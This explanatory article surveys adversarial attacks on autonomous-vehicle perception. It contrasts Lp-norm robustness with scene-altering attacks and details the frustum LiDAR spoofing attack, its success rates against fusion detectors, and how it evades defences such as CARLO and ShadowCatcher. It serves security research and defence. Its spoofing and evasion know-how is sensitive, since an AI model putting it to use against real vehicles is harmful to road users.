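# Attacks that change the scene: why Lp-norm robustness does not protect perception networks

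## How a vehicle detects objects and what Lp robustness measures

Perception is the part of an autonomous system that turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions. In an automated car, deep neural networks do most of this work using camera images and laser measurements, and the planning and control software acts on their output. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make such networks fail. Much of the work on defences has measured the size of those changes with a family of mathematical functions called Lp norms, and researchers commonly call a network robust when no change below a certain size alters its output.

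Some attacks do not fit that description. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues showed in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that false laser points placed in line with a real car can mislead detectors that combine camera and laser data. They named this the frustum attack. Two of the same researchers, Hallyburton and Pajic, later argued in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) that deep networks only match patterns, that hardening them cannot stop attacks that change the structure of a scene, and that security analysis built around Lp norms overlooks such attacks. Others blame the field's narrow definition of an attack or the limits of the sensors. Judging between these positions requires knowing how a car detects objects and what an Lp norm measures.

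### Cameras, LiDAR and bounding boxes

A camera records a dense grid of pixels. Each pixel corresponds to a direction but not a distance, so a single image does not show whether an object is small and near or large and far. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Combining each distance with the pulse's direction gives a 3D position, and one scan produces a set of these positions called a point cloud. The cloud can cover the full circle around the vehicle, but it is sparse compared with an image. Hallyburton and colleagues describe the two sensors as complementary because cameras are cheap and give high resolution, while LiDAR measures depth and copes better with some bad weather.

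A detector is a network that searches this data for objects. For each object, it returns a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a confidence score and a bounding box. The box is usually a flat rectangle for an image; for a point cloud, it is a 3D box with a position, size and heading.

Engineers compare two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For 3D boxes, they use volume instead of area. For example, if two rectangles are each 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side, they share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is about 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. It can also be used to compare sensors. Software projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image and computes its IoU with the camera detector's box.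 Hallyburton and Pajic examine this kind of agreement.

Benchmarks also use IoU to define errors. They set a threshold, and a detection whose IoU with every real object falls below it is a false positive. A real object that no detection matches is a false negative. On the road, a false positive can cause emergency braking or a needless lane change, and a false negative can lead to a collision with an object missing from the planner's input. A box in the wrong place produces both errors, since the real car goes unmatched and the reported car does not exist. Hallyburton and colleagues treat this as a separate outcome, called translation, because counting the two errors separately hides the fact that perception still reports one car, several metres from its real position.

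### Three ways to combine the sensors

Camera-LiDAR fusion combines data, features or detections from the two sensors into one estimate of the scene. Hallyburton and colleagues distinguish three widely used designs.

In a cascaded design, one sensor's detections guide the search through the other's data. Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet, for example, start from a 2D box in the camera image. A second network then searches for the object among the LiDAR points in the box's frustum, the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects into the box. Some cascaded detectors return exactly one 3D box for each 2D box, so if they return a false object, they miss the real one.

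AVOD and EPNet merge sensor data earlier, at the level of learned features, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes from raw data. They then output a single set of boxes based on both sensors. Baidu's driving software Apollo instead runs a separate detector for each sensor and matches the detections afterwards, for instance in the tracking module, which links detections from successive moments into paths.

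The design affects where a system could detect a disagreement between camera and LiDAR. Apollo's approach produces two lists that a program can compare directly. A design that merges features may not produce separate camera and LiDAR detections to compare, and in a cascade the camera has already determined which regions the LiDAR network processes.

### The Lp threat model

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. This definition does not require the change to be small. However, the early examples that caught the attention of deep-learning researchers were photographs altered too faintly for people to notice, and a large literature on changes of limited size followed.

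To put a number on size, treat an image as a list of n pixel values. If the attacker changes the first value by δ₁, the second by δ₂ and so on, the Lp norm of the change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains the three common versions of the Lp norm. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞, the limit as p grows, is the size of the largest change to any single value. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values changed.

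A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the standard one in this literature, the attacker starts from a natural image x and may change it by at most ε (epsilon), submitting any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. A common setting for image classifiers is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

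Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. Clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the worst change is usually too hard to compute for a large network. Testers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and report the model's accuracy under those attacks. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it has often been well above the true value. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 published defences that later evaluations had found weaker than first reported.

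The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part is an attack that finds the allowed change to each training image that increases the loss the most. The outer part is ordinary training on these changed images. If the loss stays small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack works, but this guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside the allowed set.

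The field has made real progress on this measure. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, and the most robust one on CIFAR-10 kept 75.28% accuracy under the 8/255 limit. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, so the gain is approximate. The most robust model's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, which is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best model without adversarial training. All four benchmarks in Bunzel's comparison test image classification, in which a model gives each picture one label, and none tests whether a model can draw a box around an object or estimate its distance.

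### Why researchers settled on small changes

Researchers limited attacks to small changes mainly so that they could score models without labelling new images. Having people label every attack image is slow and expensive, but if the change is small enough, the original label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. Goodfellow, who had helped to establish the approach, called it a "toy game" and a tool for basic research, not a model of real security. He also rejected the common belief that the point was to keep changes invisible. Ideally, researchers would test models on every possible input, but they use the ε-ball because they can reuse the original label there.

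*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) shows why attacks outside that region are harder to judge. It proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, with no limit on perturbation size, and a panel of human judges all had to agree on each image.

One early justification for preferring L∞ was that digital sensors round off tiny differences anyway, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described as "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". Goodfellow later gave a better one, using images of handwritten digits. Random noise that altered each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, left a 4 recognisable. Yet measured by L2, the noise was a bigger change (4.8) than the difference between a 4 and a 9 in the same collection (2.83). L∞ puts the two in the right order, because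 an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly cannot erase a stroke. The noise measured 0.3, while different digits were at least 0.76 apart (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s).

Lp limits also had a scientific justification, because a precise threat model makes a claim of robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues conceded that these limits match real threats poorly and that robustness within them does not imply robustness in more realistic settings. But they thought a model that fails against small changes would almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Gilmer and colleagues were more critical of work that presented itself as security research. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to keep changes indistinguishable from the original and could not find a compelling example.

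### A checkerboard moved by one square

An image can change by the largest possible Lp distance and still show the same thing. Suppose an image shows a checkerboard of eight squares by eight, each square 10 pixels wide, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. The image has 6,400 pixels. If the pattern slides one square to the right and continues at the edge, the image still shows a checkerboard, but every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The L0 size of the change is 6,400, the L2 size is √6,400 = 80, and the L∞ size is 1. Each of these is the largest value possible for an image of this kind, and the L∞ size is about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255.

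Painting one black square white changes 100 pixels and has an L2 size of 10, an eighth of the shift's, but anyone who looks at the board will see the fault.

Moving an ordinary photograph by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm, as Gilmer and colleagues observed. Conversely, deleting a few important edges can change what people see while changing the image only slightly in Lp norm, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022). In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), small rotations and shifts alone significantly reduced the accuracy of image classifiers. Brown and colleagues cited this as an example of a defence against pixel changes that does not protect against rotation. Even robustness under one Lp norm typically does not carry over to another, according to *Adversarial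 Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021).

### Size in a point cloud

The size of a change is harder to define for LiDAR data than for images. An image has a fixed grid, so each pixel in the altered version has a counterpart in the original. In a point cloud, which has no grid, the number of points varies from scan to scan and a new point can appear anywhere in space. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, gave these as reasons that methods built for images do not transfer directly.

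If an attacker only moves existing points, the Lp formula still works, because every point keeps its partner. It then has the checkerboard's problem. Shift the 100 points that a car returned by five metres along the road and the L2 size of the change is 50 metres, an enormous figure, while the shape remains exactly that of a car. Once points appear or vanish, the formula has no pairs to subtract. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, describe the two usual substitutes. Both start by finding, for each point in one cloud, the nearest point in the other. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of these gaps. The Chamfer distance takes their sum or average. (Both commonly use squared gaps.)

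The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances can differ greatly. If a cloud of 1,000 points gains one stray point 10 metres from its nearest neighbour, the squared Hausdorff distance is 100, but the averaged Chamfer distance, measured from the new cloud to the old, is about 0.1. A limit on the average therefore allows a few points to move very far. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) reports that an attack under a Chamfer limit moved only a few points, but moved them far.

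The distance also depends on the direction of measurement. Xiang and colleagues measured only from the altered cloud to the original, which suited them because they did not allow points to be removed. Deleting points leaves this one-way distance at zero, since every remaining point is exactly where it was. Both distances also ignore the number of points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) notes that adding exact copies of existing points leaves both at zero. Xiang and colleagues used six measures for different kinds of change, including a count of added points and the width of an added cluster. These measures describe how much a cloud has changed and roughly where, but not whether the new points form a pedestrian.

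### Three meanings of "semantic attack"

Researchers often call attacks outside the Lp framework "semantic", and they mean at least three things by it.

In much of the literature on images, a semantic attack changes an input heavily but leaves the right answer recognisable. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes Hosseini and Poovendran's "Semantic Adversarial Examples" (2018), which shift the hue and saturation of a whole picture. A car with odd colours is still a car, so a classifier that gives another answer is wrong. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes "semantic-preserving" changes, including rotation and other spatial distortions. The checkerboard is also an attack of this kind. Whoever makes the change can describe it with a meaningful parameter, such as an angle or a colour shift, and knows the correct label in advance,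 so testing remains fairly simple even without a small ε.

Hallyburton and Pajic use "semantic" for nearly the opposite case, attacks that "alter a scene's semantic structure". These scene-altering attacks make perception report an object as present, absent or moved when the real scene has not changed. If false LiDAR points form the shape of a car 30 metres ahead, a detector that returns "car, 30 metres" may have interpreted its data as its designers intended, but the answer is wrong because the road is empty there. A tester cannot rely on the original label in the same way as with a recoloured photograph, because the altered data can be exactly what a different, ordinary scene would have produced.

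The third meaning concerns consequences for the whole vehicle, whatever the change to the input looks like. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, stress that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so an error can grow before it reaches the brakes or steering. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must already cope with stop signs that have blown over or were never put up, so one misread sign need not cause a crash. By this standard, an attack that makes a car appear 10 metres farther away than it is would be serious if the vehicle then failed to brake in time, but harmless if the vehicle was going to turn off before reaching the car.

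## The frustum attack on camera and LiDAR fusion

LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker sends the sensor a false pulse to make it record a point where there is nothing, and the timing of the pulse determines how far away the point appears. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents a spoofing attack that needs no access to the victim's detector. The attack exploits the fact that LiDAR detectors do not learn which objects should hide others, and it can make them report a car on an empty stretch of road.

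Hallyburton and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022, call this naive spoofing because the attacker ignores the other sensors. If the LiDAR data contains a car but the camera image shows empty road in the same direction, a system with both sensors can use the mismatch to reject the car. Several researchers had therefore suggested that fusion would protect vehicles, but nobody had tested the idea systematically.

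The team tested it on KITTI, a public dataset of synchronised camera and LiDAR recordings with labelled boxes around the objects. Naive spoofing at close range had high success rates against all three LiDAR-only detectors tested. The same spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against the fusion detectors Frustum-PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD, and less than 1% against some of them.

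EPNet was the exception, which Hallyburton and colleagues attribute to its high rate of false positives. Nearly 40% of its detections on unaltered KITTI data matched no real object, and it produced 2.2 times as many false positives as AVOD. A detector that reports objects on such weak evidence in normal use may well do the same with spoofed evidence, though the team did not test this explanation. The type of fusion cannot explain the difference, because AVOD and EPNet both merge learned features.

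*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, offers some independent support for the AVOD result. It describes a study in which ordinary spoofing also failed against AVOD because the camera data corrected the error. The same study then used a search algorithm to find false LiDAR points that fooled a fusion model without touching the camera. The frustum attack also gets past the camera, but it needs no such optimisation.

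### Why the false points agree with the camera

In the simplest model of a camera, the width of an object in the image depends on its real width W and its distance Z:

width in pixels = f × W / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. If f = 1,000, an object 1.8 m wide at 20 m is 1,000 × 1.8 / 20 = 90 pixels wide in the image. An object 3.6 m wide at 40 m is also 90 pixels wide, so pixel width alone cannot distinguish the two.

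The same holds for single points. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z). If all three coordinates double, the 2s cancel and the point stays on the same pixel. Every pixel therefore corresponds to a straight line running out from the camera, and the lines through a 2D box fill its frustum. The frustum behind the 90-pixel box is 1.8 m wide at 20 m and 3.6 m wide at 40 m.

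In a frustum attack, the attacker puts false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real car, either in front of the car or behind it. The camera detector correctly identifies a car in that direction. When the fusion software projects the false points into the image, they fall inside the detector's bounding box, as the car's own points do. The attacker only has to know roughly where a real car is, and doesn't need to read or alter the camera's data.

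The two sensors' detections match in direction but may differ in size. A false car of normal width at 40 m would fill only 45 of the box's 90 pixels, so software that compared the sizes strictly could detect a large displacement. Software can also estimate distance from a single image if it has learned how wide cars usually are. The distance is completely ambiguous only if the software uses the camera's geometry alone, and a standard 2D detection contains no estimate of distance.

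### Seven detectors and 75 million simulated attacks

Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight perception systems. Three of them, PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR, used only LiDAR and organised the point cloud in different ways. Four were the fusion detectors from the naive spoofing tests, and the eighth was Baidu's Apollo. The large simulation covered the first seven, with an average of 11 million attacks on each and more than 75 million in total. They tested Apollo separately, in a single simulated traffic scene.

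The team targeted one car at a time, using every car in KITTI's validation set that the detector found in the unaltered data. Including cars that the detector had already missed would have exaggerated the attack's ability to hide them. For each target, the team varied the number of false points and their distance from the car, then recorded whether the detector reported a false car at the chosen place and whether it still reported the real one. The attack was black-box, meaning that it did not use the networks' parameters, design or outputs.

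A target counted as "attackable" if at least one of the combinations tried on it worked. For false positives, nearly 100% of targets between 15 and 60 metres away were attackable, except for a dip for Frustum-ConvNet between 40 and 60 metres. The share of individual attempts that succeeded may have been lower.

A high share of cars can be attackable even if most attempts fail. Suppose each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent. After 50 attempts on the same car, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This example is only illustrative, because the 5% is invented and real attempts on the same car are not independent. The "nearly 100%" figure is also not comparable with the "less than 5%" for naive spoofing, which counts successes per attempt. On a road, an attacker who cannot query the detector cannot try many combinations for the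 same instant and keep the best.

The study also plotted success rates for separate combinations. Success rose with the target's distance and levelled off as the number of false points grew. It was low when the false points lay very close to the real car, where a detector tends to merge the two into one object. The team suspected that one choice of settings would work against many detectors, but said they had tested this only implicitly.

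Hiding a real car was harder than creating a false one. But for cars 35 metres away, some combination hid about half of the targets from every detector except EPNet.

Successful attacks needed few points. For each attackable car, the team recorded the smallest number of points that had produced a false positive, and the average was below 20 for nearly all detectors and distances. In one example, Frustum-PointNet received 238 real points from a car 25 metres away and 20 false points several metres behind it, and it placed its box around the false points. Because Frustum-PointNet returns only one 3D box per camera box, it also failed to detect the real car.

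Those 20 points formed a random cluster without the outline of a car. Across the study, random clusters worked about as well as the patterns that earlier attackers had copied from partly hidden vehicles. A detector that reports a car from a perfect copy of a car's LiDAR returns may still be working as intended, but that is much harder to say of a detector that selects a loose cluster over a well-measured vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues found that the space behind the target, its shadow, was especially vulnerable, but they could not say why. They suggested that the networks might have overfitted to accidental features of their training data, or that empty space might be an inherent weak point. Hallyburton and Pajic's 2025 argument about pattern matching builds on this attack.

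### Defences against naive spoofing

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three of the existing defences against LiDAR spoofing, running nearly 25,000 frustum attacks on each. They placed the false points behind the target car in every attack. They had to rebuild all three defences because no source code was available.

Sun and colleagues introduced CARLO, which checks whether laser pulses seem to pass through a detected object. A solid car would stop them, so if LiDAR records many points beyond the car's supposed position, the car is probably false. They reported that CARLO reduced the average success rate of their attack to 5.5%. The check has little evidence to use when the false car is behind a real one, because the real car blocks most of the pulses that would otherwise pass through the false one.

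ShadowCatcher uses related reasoning. A solid object leaves a region behind it that LiDAR cannot measure, and ShadowCatcher rejects a detection if this shadow looks abnormal. The table shows the share of frustum attacks that still succeeded against each of these two defences, and the share of real objects that ShadowCatcher wrongly rejected.

| Fusion detector | Attacks that got past CARLO | Attacks that got past ShadowCatcher | Real objects ShadowCatcher rejected |
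|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum-PointNet | 99.76% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

ShadowCatcher stopped the most attacks on Frustum-PointNet, but there it also discarded almost every real object, which no vehicle could tolerate. Hallyburton and colleagues tested their own version of ShadowCatcher, which performed worse than the original researchers had reported, even against naive spoofing. They attribute the gap to unrealistic assumptions by the original researchers, who had tuned the defence on their test data and given it the true positions of objects instead of a detector's output. The CARLO results do not have this problem, because the rebuilt CARLO matched the published results against naive spoofing at close range.

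The third defence, SVF, changes the detector itself so that it uses the front view, the scene as seen from the sensor, alongside the 3D points. This requires retraining, which the team did only for PointPillars. 90.3% of the frustum attacks still succeeded against the retrained network, because points in line with a real car also look normal from the front.

CARLO had other weaknesses that did not depend on fusion. Its accuracy fell as the false car moved farther away, because a distant object covers a smaller angle and fewer pulses can pass through it. In one test at 30 metres, CARLO did little better than guessing. An attacker could also make CARLO discard a real car by adding false points behind it, which made it look as if pulses had passed through the car. This worked on more than 40% of cars at 50 metres.

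Hallyburton and colleagues did not test a fourth defence, LIFE, but they argue that it would fail against the frustum attack because of the comparisons it makes. LIFE compares LiDAR with stereo cameras, a pair of cameras whose slightly different views allow software to calculate distance. In principle, this removes the ambiguity that the attack exploits. However, one part of LIFE compares detections only after projecting them into the 2D image, where the false points are consistent with the camera's view. Another part picks a small number of features in the camera images, calculates their 3D positions and looks for matching LiDAR points. The real car's points still provide matches, and extra points elsewhere may never be compared. A third part predicts what each sensor should record, but it also compares the results in the front view.

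LIFE's developers had reported that it could not detect most false points behind or very near existing objects, which supports the argument. The project's web page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher as defences that the attack has evaded, but says only that the earlier work suggests the same for LIFE.

### From a single frame to the brakes

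A false car in one LiDAR scan may have no effect on driving, because vehicles combine detections over time. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where a tracked object should be next and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. Before using a detection, the filter applies a gate. It calculates

g = zᵀ Q⁻¹ z

where z is the difference between the predicted and detected positions and Q describes how uncertain that difference is. If g exceeds a threshold, the filter ignores the detection. In one dimension, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres and the common 99% threshold, the gate would accept anything within about 1.3 metres of the prediction. A sudden jump of 10 metres would fail. A false object that moves smoothly can pass every time, because each accepted detection also shifts the next prediction.

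Hallyburton and colleagues built such a tracker on top of Frustum-PointNet and examined two scenes. In the first, a car stood 35 metres away across an intersection. Over two seconds, the attack produced ten false clusters that moved as if the car were accelerating towards the victim. Frustum-PointNet detected eight of the ten as a car. The tracker accepted all eight and predicted a collision in just over one second.

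The second scene was a motorway, with the victim following another car at the same speed. The tracker already had a precise estimate of the lead car's path, which is harder to corrupt. Five false detections over one second, each slightly farther away, still made the lead car appear to pull ahead at an increasing speed. The team predicted that adaptive cruise control would then speed up and close the gap to the real car, but they did not run a cruise control system to test this. The two selected scenes show that the gate can fail, but they don't measure how often it would.

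The team tested the attack's effect on Apollo through to the vehicle's control commands. They recorded camera and LiDAR data in a driving simulator, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it and then replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. Apollo first followed a real car normally. When the false points appeared between the two vehicles, it detected a new object nearby, braked hard and stopped in the middle of the lane.

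The team used a replay because they could not find a way to alter the simulator's sensor data in real time, so Apollo's reaction could not change what its sensors recorded afterwards. They considered this acceptable because the control commands in the normal and attacked runs matched until the emergency braking began, which is the result that matters. They had also planned to put false points behind the real car, where the other detectors were weakest, but Apollo could hardly perform evasive manoeuvres even when a simulated car drove straight at it. Apollo's place among the eight vulnerable systems therefore depends on one scene, in which the false object was in front of the target.

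The team also noted that KITTI is small and may not represent everyday driving, and that no one had yet shown the attack with the spoofer and the victim's sensor moving relative to each other. In their own test with a physical LiDAR, they placed false points behind a real car while both devices stood still. In Power Systems Design's *Objects in Driverless Car Sensors may be Closer Than They Appear* (2022), a reprint of a Duke University press release, Pajic saw little risk of people setting up lasers to trick passing cars on the highway. He worried more about military vehicles, which can be valuable enough to justify the effort, and about hackers who might create the points in software and attack many vehicles at once.

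### Moving the attack inside the sensor

*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of this software threat. The attacker has compromised the LiDAR, for example through its supply chain, and rewrites the measured distances before the data reaches the car's computer. The attacker cannot access the camera or the detection software. In the frustum version, the attacker finds a car in the LiDAR data, erases it and redraws it nearer or farther along the same line of sight.

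This study comes closer to measuring how often a frustum attack works, because the team fixed the settings in advance and tested whole driving sequences, 36 from KITTI and 135 from the larger and more complex nuScenes dataset. The fusion system ran PointPillars on the LiDAR data and a separate detector on the camera images, then combined their detections in a tracker. A sequence counted as unsafe if, in at least one frame, the attack changed the number of objects that a standard safety formula classed as dangerous. By this rather lenient measure, the attack made 60% of the KITTI sequences and 57% of the nuScenes sequences unsafe.

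Adding a false car without regard to the camera made 56% of the KITTI sequences and 36% of the nuScenes sequences unsafe. Against LiDAR alone, the same attack had succeeded in 97% and 100%. The camera helped considerably, but the system was still much more vulnerable than three of the four fusion detectors in the 2022 study, which were nearly immune. On KITTI, matching the camera gave the attacker almost no advantage. The attacks and fusion systems in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show that resistance to naive spoofing depends on the design of the fusion system, not just on having a second sensor.

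Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences. The first separately scores each sensor's support for a tracked object and raises an alarm when the scores diverge. It reduced the unsafe sequences under the frustum attack only to 35% on KITTI and 41% on nuScenes, because the camera still supports an object in the right direction. The second defence uses a network that estimates 3D positions from a single image, using context. It tracks the camera's 3D detections and the LiDAR's separately before comparing them, so a car at 15 metres in one track and 30 in the other no longer counts as a match. This reduced the unsafe sequences under the same attack to zero on KITTI and 1% on nuScenes.

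Those figures need a large qualification because the second defence rejects an object when the sensors disagree about it, whether the attacker has added a false car or moved a real one. It therefore removes the phantom without recovering the real car. On KITTI, the frustum attack still caused 0.41 additional missed tracks per frame, compared with 0.50 for the system that used LiDAR alone. The safety measure counted only cases in which the vehicle perceived danger on a safe road. It did not count cases in which the vehicle perceived a clear road with a real car ahead, which is the more dangerous error.

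Stereo cameras might help supply the distance information that a single camera lacks. In the 2022 press release that Power Systems Design reprinted, Hallyburton called them a more reliable consistency check. But he said that no one had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether stereo and LiDAR data agree, or what to do when they don't. A car would also need several pairs of cameras to cover its whole surroundings. Pajic suggested that nearby cars could share data, because a physical attack is unlikely to reach many of them at once.

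### Newer fusion detectors

No one appears to have published a test of the original frustum attack on newer detectors that merge camera and LiDAR features. The closest evidence is from *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates LiDAR spoofing on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. It includes one camera-LiDAR detector, LoGoNet (2023). The false cars did not have to line up with anything in the camera image, so the benchmark tested naive spoofing.

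LoGoNet detected the false car in 11% to 37% of cases, depending on the number of points and on whether the false car stayed fixed to the road or moved with the victim. CenterPoint, an older detector that uses only LiDAR, detected it in 10% to 32%, so the camera gave LoGoNet no visible advantage. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses image features to enrich the LiDAR features and does not explicitly check whether the two sensors agree. A strong enough pattern in the LiDAR data can therefore lead to a detection even when nothing in the image supports it. If LoGoNet detects a false car that is missing from the image, there is little reason to expect it to miss one that also seems to appear there, though only a test could establish that.

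Better detectors in the benchmark were often easier to fool. Some combine several successive scans, and the most vulnerable of these accepted up to 54% of the false cars. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method teaches networks to accept inserted cars. Engineers copy the LiDAR points of real cars and paste them into other scenes, often ignoring what should be hidden from view. The evidence is indirect because it comes from adding a memory module to one detector, not from retraining detectors without the pasted cars.

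*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) attacks another fusion detector, MVX-Net, through its LiDAR input alone. The attack hides real cars by adding points above them. In a test on 100 cars, its success rate rose from 39% with 20 points to 99% with 200. It uses the network's gradients to adjust the points, so unlike the frustum attack, it requires access to the model. Yang and colleagues doubted that random points in the camera's field of view could reliably deceive a fusion model, and the 2022 attackability figures do not rule out their view.

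The name "frustum attack" now has a second meaning. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) use it for removing or shifting the real points in narrow slices of the LiDAR's view. They calculated which slices of a car most influence a detector and attacked only those. This hid cars while altering fewer slices than earlier methods needed. Both detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, use LiDAR alone, so the experiments did not test agreement with a camera.

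Other researchers have started to attack both sensors together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated a false object in the camera image and a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place, so the attacker does not need a real car in the camera's view. They inserted both into recorded data and did not build the physical equipment. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, proposes a similar combination and describes attacks on the fusion process as "relatively under-explored".

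## The view that pattern-matching networks cannot be hardened against scene changes

Hallyburton and Pajic presented their argument in May 2025 at a conference on neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. They describe the paper as early work, and much of it proposes a new design for perception. Their case against existing detectors has five steps:

1. Deep networks match statistical patterns and do not reason about what they detect.
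2. Security analysis has concentrated on changes with a limited Lp norm.
3. Real attackers can change the structure of a scene by adding, removing or moving an object.
4. The networks' design makes them accept such changes, because they recognise an object in the same way wherever it appears.
5. Hardening existing networks will therefore not be enough, and perception needs a way to reason about how objects relate to each other.

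The claim that pattern-matching networks cannot be hardened against scene changes rests on the history of failed defences. Researchers tried adversarial training, ensembles of several networks, and distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs, but attackers who adapted to each defence kept defeating it. Inferring a limit of pattern matching from these failures is the weakest step in the argument, since defences can also fail because they were badly designed. Hallyburton and Pajic contrast these networks with human perception, which uses context to interpret ambiguous data and to notice when objects do not fit together. They accept that some defences work against Lp attacks, but say these same defences fail when the scene changes.

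Their main example of a scene change is the frustum attack, which gives a car a false position that is still consistent with the camera image. They define the attacker by the effect on the list of detected objects, so the same analysis covers laser spoofing, physical objects built to mislead LiDAR, and compromised software. An Lp limit would exclude many of these attacks from the analysis.

### Equivariance and the car that moves down the road

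The claim about the networks' design depends on a property called equivariance. Let x be an input, g a transformation such as a shift, and f the network. The network is equivariant to g if

f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

A network is equivariant to shifts if shifting the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then shifting its output. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change, so f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the network and g is the shift. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with images in *Geometric Deep Learning*. The label "cat" should stay the same when the cat moves across the picture, but a mask that marks the cat's pixels should move with it.

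Suppose a car 20 metres ahead returns 100 LiDAR points, and a detector draws a box around them. If those points move 30 metres farther away, an equivariant detector draws the same box at 50 metres. The box's position shifts with the points (equivariance), while its size and the label "car" stay the same (invariance). The detector produces the same output whether the car drove there or an attacker moved the points.

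Engineers build this property into networks deliberately. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about cars in one place also applies elsewhere. In *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2022) give the same equation for a LiDAR detector. They note that the sparse convolutions used in many such detectors are equivariant to shifts, but not to rotations or reflections. They added equivariance to those two by running the same weights on six rotated and reflected copies of each point cloud. Their detector ranked first for cars on the KITTI leaderboard in August 2022.

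Training can reinforce the effect. Wu and colleagues also took nearby cars from the training data, moved them farther away, thinned their points to match the new distance and taught the detector to report them as cars. This helps the detector find distant vehicles, which return few points, but it also trains the detector to accept a relocated car.

However, the equation describes a shift of the whole scene, whereas an attacker moves only one object. Hallyburton and Pajic's conclusion follows only if the detector classifies a cluster mainly by the points in and near it. A detector that also used the surroundings could reject the relocated car and still be equivariant, because shifting the whole scene would shift the surroundings too.

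Equivariance isn't unique to neural networks. A handwritten rule that labelled every cluster of the right size and shape a car would also label the moved points a car. The argument therefore supports checking an object against its surroundings, whether with a network or a set of rules.

### Why voting on subsets does not help

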